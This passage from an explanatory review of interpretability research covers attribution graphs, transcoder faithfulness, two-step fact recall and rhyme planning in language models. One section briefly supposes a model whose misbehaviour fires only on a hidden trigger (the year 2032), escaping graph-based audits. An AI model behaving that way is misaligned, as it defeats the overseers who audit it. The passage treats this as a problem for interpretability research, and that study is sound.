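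score(i, j) = Σ a(f) · a(g) · v(f)ᵀ·QK·v(g) + terms for biases and errors

Here f runs over the features active at position i and g over those active at position j, a is a feature's activation, and v is its direction in the residual stream. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention score.

Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which heads were responsible for each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge can pass through a chain of heads in different layers. If each layer has ten heads and information can also bypass them all, there are 11 options per layer and 11⁵ = 161,051 routes through five layers. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer.

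In the "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers found that one group of heads first marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from what these heads could match, the model predicted common aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend to "correct answer" features, which are active on 1945. Suppressing these features there and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

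The researchers also used the method to study how the model answers whether a banana is yellow and whether a banana is red. Similar features at the word "banana" contributed to both answers, but through different heads. One group of heads reads from "banana" when the color fits, and another does so when it doesn't. The original graphs would have hidden this difference because they add up the contributions of all heads.

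How much attention a head gives to one position also depends on the scores of the other positions, since the weights must sum to one. If there are only two positions and the first has a score of 3, it gets 88% of the attention when the second has a score of 1, but only 12% when the second has a score of 5. Explaining the head's attention therefore requires explaining both scores. The new method breaks down the scores at every position, but researchers have to find by hand which of the other positions are important.

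With sparse autoencoders, the steps through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so the explanation of those steps may hold only very close to the prompt. The errors also remain. In the multiple-choice example, error nodes prevented Kamath and colleagues from fully tracing how the "correct answer" features arose, which is the part of the computation that determines the right year.

### Features that stay off

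A model can produce an output because a feature stays off. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default when it responds to a user. Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress these default features.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default contributes 4 to the preactivation of a "can't answer" feature and that recognizing the name Michael Jordan contributes −6. The total is −2, so the feature is off and gets no node. A graph of the model's answer about Jordan's sport would include the steps that lead to "basketball" but omit the reason the model answered at all.

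To find such features, the researchers compared prompts about known people with prompts about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin". The "can't answer" features are active for the invented name, so the comparison reveals them. They can then be added to the graph for Michael Jordan, where researchers can trace what suppressed them.

This works well when someone already suspects what the relevant contrast is. Otherwise there are too many candidates, since nearly all of the transcoder's 30 million features are off at any given token. Ameisen and colleagues suggest, as future work, searching for inactive features that would switch on if a single other feature were removed. Hidden triggers make the problem serious. If a model misbehaves only in 2032, the features behind that behavior may be off in every graph made before then, and a researcher would have to guess the trigger to choose a useful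 contrasting prompt.

### Whether the original model takes the same steps

A graph with no error nodes could still describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues used two main methods to test mechanistic faithfulness, which is how closely the replacement model's responses to interventions match the original model's.

In one test on 20 prompts, researchers switched off the features in each graph one at a time in the original model and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph had predicted. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter most to which others, but it does not show that the predicted sizes of the effects are right. Some of the agreement is also built in, because constrained patching nearly guarantees that direct effects will match the graph.

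In the other, more demanding test, the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared how the two models' internal activity shifted at each later layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the shifts was about 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. A value of 1 would mean that the shifts pointed in the same direction. The normalized squared error was about 0.4, which is substantial for a single layer.

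The differences grew considerably over later layers. The direction of the shifts became gradually less accurate, and their size could become very inaccurate, possibly because the local replacement model holds the normalization denominators fixed. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size, even though they reconstruct the model's activity better. Training bigger transcoders alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

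These results are hard to reconcile with the many interventions in the case studies that worked as predicted. Part of the explanation may be that those interventions are easier tests, because they change whole supernodes at the most responsive layers. A graph can pass such a test even if many of its individual connections are wrong.

The size of an intervention's effect can also depend more on the transcoder than on the model. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used the same procedure with several cross-layer transcoders to steer open models toward a different word. The best result for each transcoder ranged from 3.8 times as likely to around ten million times as likely, and the differences followed the transcoder rather than the model. A weak effect with one transcoder is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use a mechanism. Large ratios can also mislead, since in one case the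 word became 33,860 times as likely but still had a probability of only 0.009.

### Why transcoders can learn the wrong mechanism

The training objective rewards a transcoder for accurate outputs and few active features, but does not directly reward it for using the same steps as the original model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, gives the simple example of a model that takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one separately. A transcoder trained on random, mostly zero inputs learns this correctly, with one feature for each number's positive values and another for its negative values.

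Olah then repeated one input in the training data, a list of three 1s followed by zeros. The correct solution uses three features on this input. The transcoder instead learned a single feature that detects the whole input and produces the whole output, because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. It had memorized an example that the original model processed like any other. Its output on the training data was still good, but a transcoder that works differently from the model may give different results on new inputs.

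One possible fix is to train the transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian, which describes how each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original model, changing the first number affects only the first output, but with the memorized feature it affects the first three. Penalizing this difference removed the memorized feature in Olah's example, although some other features remained slightly distorted. He warns that an exact match may be undesirable in real models, because superposition adds many small effects to the Jacobian that researchers would not want to reproduce.

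Training also rewards cross-layer transcoders for skipping steps, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. The researchers hand-built a two-layer network that decides whether exactly one of inputs a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs but used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features recognized particular combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can't write to later layers, did learn the second step.

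The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature has four decoder vectors of length 1, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 4. An active feature can therefore write to more layers with little added penalty.

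A longer write-up of the same work looks for signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions about the same output. Gemma 2 2B correctly continues a passage of the MIT License, a common software license, with "sell". The cross-layer graph suggests that the model memorized the text. The per-layer graph suggests that it mostly uses general features for lists of present-tense verbs, along with some memorization. When the researchers suppressed those verb features, the model predicted "selling", and similar changes occurred with a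 made-up license.

This favors the per-layer account, but the researchers acknowledged that they didn't know the true mechanism and that the per-layer transcoder could be the wrong one. They suggested penalizing each layer's decoder vectors separately but had not yet tested this. A commenter who had tried it on Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

A more radical alternative is to do without transcoders. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the model's own weight matrices into many simple parts that add up to the original weights. For any input, only a small fraction of the parts should be necessary, and removing any combination of the others should barely change the output.

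The words "any combination" matter because parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to a value and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both might seem unnecessary, but removing only one changes the value by 5. There are far too many combinations to check, so during training the method searches for the removals that do the most damage.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their parts traded off sparsity against accuracy better than transcoders did. The method also applies to attention layers, where they found computations spread across several heads. It addresses several of the problems above at once, but the model is tiny compared with commercial ones, and it isn't yet clear how well the approach will scale.

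### What a one-in-four success rate means for general claims

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this is difficult to quantify precisely, and the figure depends on which prompts they tried and what they found satisfying. Their published examples come from the successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample". They say that even in these cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

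Selection of this kind severely limits what the successful cases can show about other prompts. Suppose researchers make graphs for 1,000 random prompts, find 250 of them readable, and see the same mechanism in 225 of those. The mechanism appears in 90% of the readable graphs, but they have found it in only 22.5% of all the prompts. The true rate could be anywhere from 22.5%, if none of the 750 unreadable cases involve the mechanism, to 97.5%, if all of them do. Making more graphs would not narrow this range unless a larger share were readable.

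The unreadable cases may also differ from the readable ones. A model might recall a fact in two steps on some prompts and copy the answer from earlier text on others. Copying depends on attention, so the graphs for those prompts would be harder to interpret, and the two-step mechanism would seem more common than it is. Researchers could reduce this bias by using the readable graphs only to form a hypothesis, then testing it with interventions on both the readable and unreadable cases.

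## Two case studies: recalling a fact in two steps and planning a rhyme

Two of the readable graphs have become the standard examples of what the method can reveal. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku names a state capital by first identifying the state. In the other, it chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. Lindsey and colleagues established both findings mainly on single prompts. Other researchers have since looked for the same mechanisms in open models and across much larger sets of prompts, with mixed results.

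### The path from Dallas to Austin

The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" contains two routes to the answer "Austin". In one, the model identifies the state as Texas and then recalls that the capital of Texas is Austin. The other skips Texas, perhaps because similar sentences in the training data made "Austin" a likely word after "capital" and "Dallas".

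On the longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The shortcut is a parallel path from the Dallas features to the answer that skips the Texas features.

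Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited one supernode at a time in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas almost unchanged. With "say a capital" inhibited, the model completed the sentence with words that were not capitals. These results fit a mechanism in which one part determines the state and another determines the kind of answer.

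Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is more specific evidence. The researchers found the California features by building a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and this graph had the same structure as the first. Nothing in the Dallas prompt favors Sacramento, so the result is hard to explain unless later parts of the model take the state as input and look up its capital.

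A successful swap shows that the route through Texas exists, but not how much of the original answer came through it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Texas route adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. Swapping in an equally strong California would leave "Austin" with 2 and give "Sacramento" 3, so the answer would change. Now suppose the Texas route adds only 1 and the shortcut adds 4. An equal swap would fail, but injecting California at five times its usual strength would still produce "Sacramento". So if the injection has to be strong, the route could be a minor one.

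Some swaps required stronger injections. In those cases, the injected features represented places other than US states, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism active on the original prompt. This is plausible, and it would mean that the mechanism is partly specialized for states rather than a general way of finding the capital of any place.

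The evidence supports the claim that, on one prompt and a few similar ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the state as an intermediate step and that this step influenced the answer. It doesn't establish that the step was necessary, since the shortcut also contributed, or how often the model uses the same intermediate step for other cities.

### A different trace of the same question

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces nearly the same sentence in Gemma 2 2B, which also answers "Austin". Its method follows the signals that cause attention heads to read from particular positions, whereas attribution graphs hold those positions fixed.

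In their trace, the token's embedding identifies Dallas as a city. Attention heads carry information about "state" to "containing" and match "containing" with "Dallas". Another head combines "capital" with the final word, "is". The MLP in layer 17 then adds a signal at "is" that causes a head in layer 18 to attend to geographic associations and move "Austin" from the Dallas position to the end of the sentence. Later layers reinforce "Austin". The description of the trace does not include a Texas step.

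The method could easily have missed Texas, so the model may have used the longer route even though the trace seems to show only the shortcut. Franco and colleagues note that their circuits do not trace what caused an MLP layer to produce a signal. If MLP layers at the Dallas position turned Dallas into Texas and then Texas into Austin, the trace would contain only the result, which the head in layer 18 picks up. The labels are also uncertain. A language model wrote them, and on a different task only 31% of the signals in Gemma 2 2B passed the researchers' interpretability test.

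The two methods therefore describe different parts of the computation, in different models. Intervening on Gemma could help reconcile them. If suppressing Texas features at the Dallas position changed what the layer 18 head carried to the end of the prompt, the Texas step would come before the part that Franco and colleagues traced.

### How often the intermediate step appears

Studies of two-step recall have standard terms for the parts of a question. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", an example from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), the source entity is the song, the bridge entity is John Lennon, and the target entity is Yoko Ono. In the Dallas question, Texas is the bridge entity.

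Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, checked for the bridge entity in 100 questions about capitals, again in Gemma 2 2B. The bridge was a US state in 50 questions, one for each state, and a country in the other 50. For each question they built an attribution graph with per-layer transcoders, pruned it to the 40 to 80 most influential nodes, and had a language model sort the features into supernodes.

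The automated sorting produced a supernode for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, the researchers found bridge features that the language model had failed to group. The last pruned graph had no such features, so the bridge entity was among the most influential parts of the graph in 99 of the 100 cases.

The sorting may be biased because the language model that did it was also given the question and the most likely answers. It could have labeled a vaguely related group of features "Texas" just because a question about Dallas ought to involve Texas. Patel and colleagues therefore tested the supernodes by intervention. Setting the bridge features to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it. This happened whether or not Gemma had answered the question correctly.

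The bridge features on wrongly answered questions show that a model can represent the right state or country and still fail to produce its capital, so finding the intermediate step doesn't guarantee that the rest of the mechanism works.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think the bridge step is not just a product of transcoders. They traced circuits for capital questions in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own MLP neurons, then automatically grouped the neurons by the input words that affected them and the output words they promoted. The resulting circuit resembled the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a step from the city to the state and another from the state to its capital. Because they used no transcoder, a transcoder's bias toward certain mechanisms cannot explain the resemblance.

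Together these studies support a claim about a narrow distribution of prompts. On short English questions about the capital of a state or country, Gemma 2 2B almost always represents the bridge entity, and that representation affects the answer. Patel and colleagues covered every US state, but with only one question for each, and they did not measure how much of each answer came through a shortcut. Two-step questions also cover much more than capitals. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) introduced a dataset of 45,595 two-step prompts that combine facts in 52 ways.

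### When two-step recall fails

Models often know two facts but cannot combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this with invented facts, so that a model could not have memorized the combined answer. When they did not write out their reasoning, models fine-tuned on these facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two of them but could combine one with a real fact they already knew.

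In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the failure in small eight-layer transformers that they trained from scratch on made-up facts. The training data contained every fact by itself, along with two-step questions that used only some of the facts (the "practiced" facts). The researchers then tested the networks on new two-step questions.

| First fact practiced? | Second fact practiced? | Accuracy on new questions |
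|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Clear improvement, later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

Success depended on the second fact. Even on the questions they got wrong, the networks formed the bridge entity correctly in their lower layers and failed afterward.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by where the network looks up each fact. On a one-step question, the lower layers look up the fact, and the upper layers only turn the result into an output token. On a two-step question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. If the network was trained on a fact only through one-step questions, its upper layers never learned to look it up.

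To test the explanation, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the unpracticed facts, presented as internal representations instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions improved substantially, even though this training included no two-step questions. The explanation would also fit the results for fine-tuned models if the real fact came second in the successful cases, since a large model's training data probably includes many real facts in combination with others.

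These networks are tiny and their facts are artificial, so a commercial model may well behave differently. But they show that a bridge entity in the graph is not enough to establish two-step recall. Researchers also need evidence that the later layers use that entity, as in the Sacramento swap.

Larger models have become better at combining facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions that a model is unlikely to have memorized, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The models had to answer without written reasoning. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

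The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with a count from 1 to 300, which gave the models more token positions to compute in. Without the count, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. The choice of facts also mattered, and Opus 4 reached 52% on better-known ones.

This evidence shows that a model's success at two-step recall varies greatly with the facts and with details of the prompt. We can therefore learn little about how a model handles obscure facts from a finding about state capitals, which are among the best-known facts in training data. The evidence is behavioral, so it doesn't show whether the models represented the bridge entity.

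### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

For the second case study, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find improvisation, in which the model writes most of the line without regard to the rhyme and picks a suitable word at the end. In that case, features for the sound of "grab it" and features for the topic would combine at the last position to promote "rabbit".

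The graph for "rabbit" instead had an important group of features on the newline token between the two lines. Features on the word "it", at the end of the first line, activated features for rhyming with that sound. The rhyming features then activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. The candidate features had positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the last position.

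Several interventions supported this reading. Suppressing the candidate-word or rhyme features at the newline, or injecting others, strongly changed the probability of the last word. To test whether position mattered, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem at each token in turn. This affected the last word only when applied at the newline.

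The candidate words also affected the words in between. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit". They also sampled 500 complete second lines for each intervention and found that the model restructured the line to reach the new final word.

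Hanna and Ameisen use these two kinds of effect to define planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the planned word will fit. They require both because a model can represent a later word without that representation affecting the words before it. For example, a model might represent "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", but it would write "is" next whether or not it knew the capital. The rabbit couplet meets both conditions, so it is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned on that prompt.

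### What the other poems add

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that in the rest, either the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words or the model may not have planned. Graphs alone cannot show which explanation is right, because they would look the same in both cases. The model could therefore have planned in anywhere from about half of these poems to all of them.

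In another experiment, the researchers injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. With "green" injected, for example, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Upon the meadow's verdant green." If both features were tried on every poem, there were 50 attempts, and the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points. One of the lines presented as a success for "rabbit" ends with "hare", so the feature may sometimes determine the ending's meaning rather than its exact word.

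This is the broadest evidence in the original study, since it comes from a random sample. But it measures how often the model follows an inserted plan, not how often it makes its own. A model that could read a planned word from the newline but seldom put one there might give the same result. Training seems unlikely to produce this ability if the model never used it, so the 70% is still some evidence that planning isn't confined to a few poems. The experiment tested only two words, so it's unclear whether others would work as well.

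Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object in *What's the plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders can't reproduce them. They and several other groups have turned to open models.

### The same couplet and many others in open models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as evidence of planning only if it promoted a future word and if suppressing it early changed the next token, changed at least one token between that one and the future word, and removed the future word from the output.

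No group of features passed this test at any point in the line. The circuit for "habit" contained features for sounds such as "et" and features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last position. Gemma 2 2B therefore appears to have improvised, much as Lindsey and colleagues had first expected Claude to do.

The test is strict, so it could miss some plans. If a model planned to end the line with "habit" but would have begun it with "A" anyway, suppressing the plan would not change the next token. Still, the contrast with Claude is a useful warning, because the two models completed the same prompt with a correct rhyme but seem to have done so differently.

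Hanna and Ameisen tested many more couplets, using 985 first lines on 43 topics and five Qwen 3 models. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Graphs for the larger models suggested that they write most of the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that mark that the line is about to end cause attention heads to read from the end of the first line. The heads bring back features for the required sound, which then make a rhyming word more likely.

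To test this account, the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The largest models then ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

The test for backward planning was less successful. The researchers removed the last word from the original line and from the line the model wrote when steered toward the new rhyme. They then had the model finish both lines while still steering it toward that rhyme. If the model had written the second line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often from that line than from the original. But it did so about equally often from both.

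The researchers also found hints of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote the phrase "in the night". When the researchers injected features of this kind while the models continued simple stories, the models often produced the corresponding word. Only a few outputs were also coherent and led up to the word with a fitting phrase, though the larger models did this more often.

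### Why some studies find planning in every model

Maar and colleagues are more positive. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan to some extent. They used steering vectors, which need no transcoder. To compute one, they took the model's average internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with, say, "pain", and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added the difference to the model's activity at a single token while it wrote a new couplet.

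Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. This result alone is weak evidence of planning, because changing the representation of the last word is much like changing the word in the prompt. A model that did not plan, and only attended to the altered word when it reached the end of its line, would also produce the new rhyme.

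The researchers therefore measured the effect on the words in between. They removed the first line and the final word from the couplets the models had written, then had the model supply a new final word. Without the first line, the model had no rhyme to match. Yet the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance in all 23 models, and steered lines gave similar results for the rhyme they had been steered toward. This suggests that the models had chosen the words in between to lead to the rhyme. One steered line, for example, changed course after "Soaring above" and continued "bathed in a golden light".

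However, the rest of the line could be connected with the rhyme without any planning. First lines that end in "night" or "light" may share topics, such as the moon, and the second line could inherit the topic without a plan for its last word. A model could also keep writing until a rhyming word happens to fit, and end the line there. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison tests more directly whether the new words help the model reach a new rhyme, and it showed little effect in Qwen 3. The evidence that small models plan backward is therefore weaker than the evidence that they keep track of the rhyme.

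### Where the model reads the rhyme

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the newline was the position where interventions worked. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect in only two of the model sizes they tested, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In the others, the last word of the first line was the position that mattered.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, obtained a similar result with different methods and models of up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the rhyming word from a model's internal activity. In the largest Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, a probe at the newline predicted the word much better than probes at later positions, so information about the rhyme was present before the second line began.

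Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used it. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the final word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied internal activity from one run into the other at a single position. The table shows the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activity in all layers at that position.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Newline |
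|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B depended on the newline. When the researchers replaced one layer at a time, the effect at the last word dropped sharply around layer 30 and the effect at the newline rose. They traced the transfer to five attention heads, which together accounted for about 90% of the largest effect from replacing a single layer at the newline.

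The other models had information about the rhyme at the newline but did not rely on it. Probe results alone are therefore not enough evidence for a mechanism, which is why the interventions on Claude are so important to the rabbit finding. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too wide to be due to chance.

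A model with a near-zero effect at the newline could still form a plan partway through the line, or read the rhyme from the last word early enough to prepare for it. But these results show that not every capable model uses the mechanism found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama 3.1 70B shows no sign of it despite having more than twice as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

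There is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a rhyme planned at the newline in one prompt, and moderate evidence that it can follow such a plan on most poems. At least two open models also rely on the newline. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how often any of these models plans a rhyme without intervention, and the evidence doesn't support the general claim that language models plan their rhymes.

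### Planning outside poetry

Models may plan more reliably when the planned word is close. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen 3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" to fit a word it has not yet written. Every model did well when the right article was "a", which is more common in English. Only the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest always chose "a".

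In the larger models, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of their mistakes. Multiplying random features did not help. The effect became much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, which suggests that the "accountant" features work partly through separate features for saying "an". These results are better evidence for a general mechanism than any single graph, because the researchers applied the same test across a whole dataset. However, they show planning only one word ahead.

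Maar and colleagues found a related effect in all 23 models they tested. When they steered a model at the end of a question toward a different answer, such as "heart" instead of "eye", they also changed how often it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

Patel and colleagues found a possible plan in Gemma 2 2B, the model that seemed to improvise its rhyme. Given the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", the model's most likely next word was "Fork", and the graph contained many features for rivers although the text mentioned no water. When they let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They report no intervention on these features, so the example only suggests planning.

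Nainani and colleagues applied their test to a larger sample for the same model, 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B had solved. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. When the model was about to write a comma after the name of the list, a feature was already promoting the "1" that it would later need to select the second item. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma. It never produced the "1" and failed the task.

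The researchers classified 13 of the 60 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, but could not classify the other 36. Some of these were ambiguous because the word the model was supposed to have planned already appeared in the prompt, and in others the intervention turned the output into nonsense. The model could have planned in anywhere from 22% to 82% of the 60 tasks, depending on how many of the unclassified ones involved planning.

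## Connections that do not depend on the prompt, and the case of addition

The studies of recall and rhyming start from chosen prompts, and their conclusions apply only to those prompts. Reading the weights of the replacement model is a more direct way to reach a general claim. A transcoder's encoder and decoder vectors are the same on every prompt, so any connection that depends only on them is also the same. If researchers could interpret these connections, they could describe a mechanism once instead of finding it again in each graph.

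### The virtual weight between two features

Take a feature s that reads from the residual stream at layer 2 and a feature t that reads from it at layer 5. If s is a cross-layer feature, it adds a vector to the outputs of layers 2, 3 and 4 before t reads the stream, and the three vectors reach t added together. The contribution of s to t's preactivation is the activation of s times the dot product of this sum with t's encoder vector:

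a(s) · ⟨d(s→2) + d(s→3) + d(s→4), e(t)⟩

Only the activation a(s) depends on the prompt. The rest is the virtual weight, which for any two features is

V(s→t) = ⟨Σ d(s→ℓ), e(t)⟩, over the layers ℓ that s writes to before t reads

If the three decoder vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their sum would be (2, 2). With an encoder vector of (0.5, 0.25), the virtual weight would be 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. An activation of 2 in s would then add 3 to the preactivation of t at the same token, whatever the rest of the prompt contained.

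A connection between different tokens has to pass through attention heads. Through one head, s contributes a(s) · Aᵢⱼ · ⟨OV·d, e(t)⟩, where d is the sum of what s has written before the head reads. The dot product is fixed, but the attention weight Aᵢⱼ changes with the prompt. If the dot product is 4, each unit of activation in s contributes 3.6 when the head gives its token 90% of the attention, and 0.04 when the head gives it 1%. Researchers could list the fixed part for every head, but Ameisen and colleagues note that the list would be of little use without explaining where each head attends. It would also omit routes through several successive heads. The virtual weight therefore describes only the direct connections within one token position.

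### Interference

Even within one position, most virtual weights are hard to interpret. In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games. A few made sense, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee, but many of the others had no clear relation to games.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) traces the problem to superposition. When many features share a few dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so unrelated features have nonzero dot products. Suppose five features share two dimensions, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon, and a layer only has to pass each feature on unchanged. The ideal weights would be 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to the others. The actual weights are 1 to itself, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to each neighbor, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81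 to each of the other two. If only one feature is active at a time, a threshold above 0.31 keeps these extra weights from affecting the output. They remain in the model, though, so anyone who reads the weights will see connections that serve no purpose.

Interference occurs when two features have a sizeable virtual weight between them but are never active together, so the weight never affects the output. To see how common this is, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined features that were never active together. The researchers call this result suggestive, because a larger sample might contain tokens on which the connections matter.

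Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe a clearer case in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer that can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight exists because the model's 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions.

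Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment research can ignore such weights, but they aren't fully convinced, and they suggest that general analysis of a model's mechanisms may depend on whether this is true. They also mention a hypothesis that interference helps to cause adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model fail. Somebody might find a prompt that activates both ends of a connection that was idle on 150 million ordinary tokens. A description that omits interference could therefore be wrong about an attack even if it is accurate about ordinary text.

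### Weighting connections by how often features fire together

Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by combining each virtual weight with statistics from a large sample of text. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, is the average contribution of the source feature over all tokens, counting only tokens where the target is active:

ERA(s→t) = E[1(a(t) > 0) · a(s)] · V(s→t)

Here E is the average over the sample, and 1(a(t) > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so a second version gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

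TWERA(s→t) = (E[a(t) · a(s)] / E[a(t)]) · V(s→t)

The following invented example has a sample of 1,000 tokens. The target is a feature for saying the name of a game. It is active on 20 of the tokens, with an activation of 2 on each, and off on the rest.

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Activation in the sample | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | 2 | 3 on ten of the target's 20 tokens | 0.06 | 3 |
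| Inside a sentence | 0.2 | 10 on all 20 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Tax law | 5 | Active only where the target is off | 0 | 0 |
| Game already named | −6 | Active only where the target is off | 0 | 0 |
| The year is 2032 | 4 | Never active | 0 | 0 |

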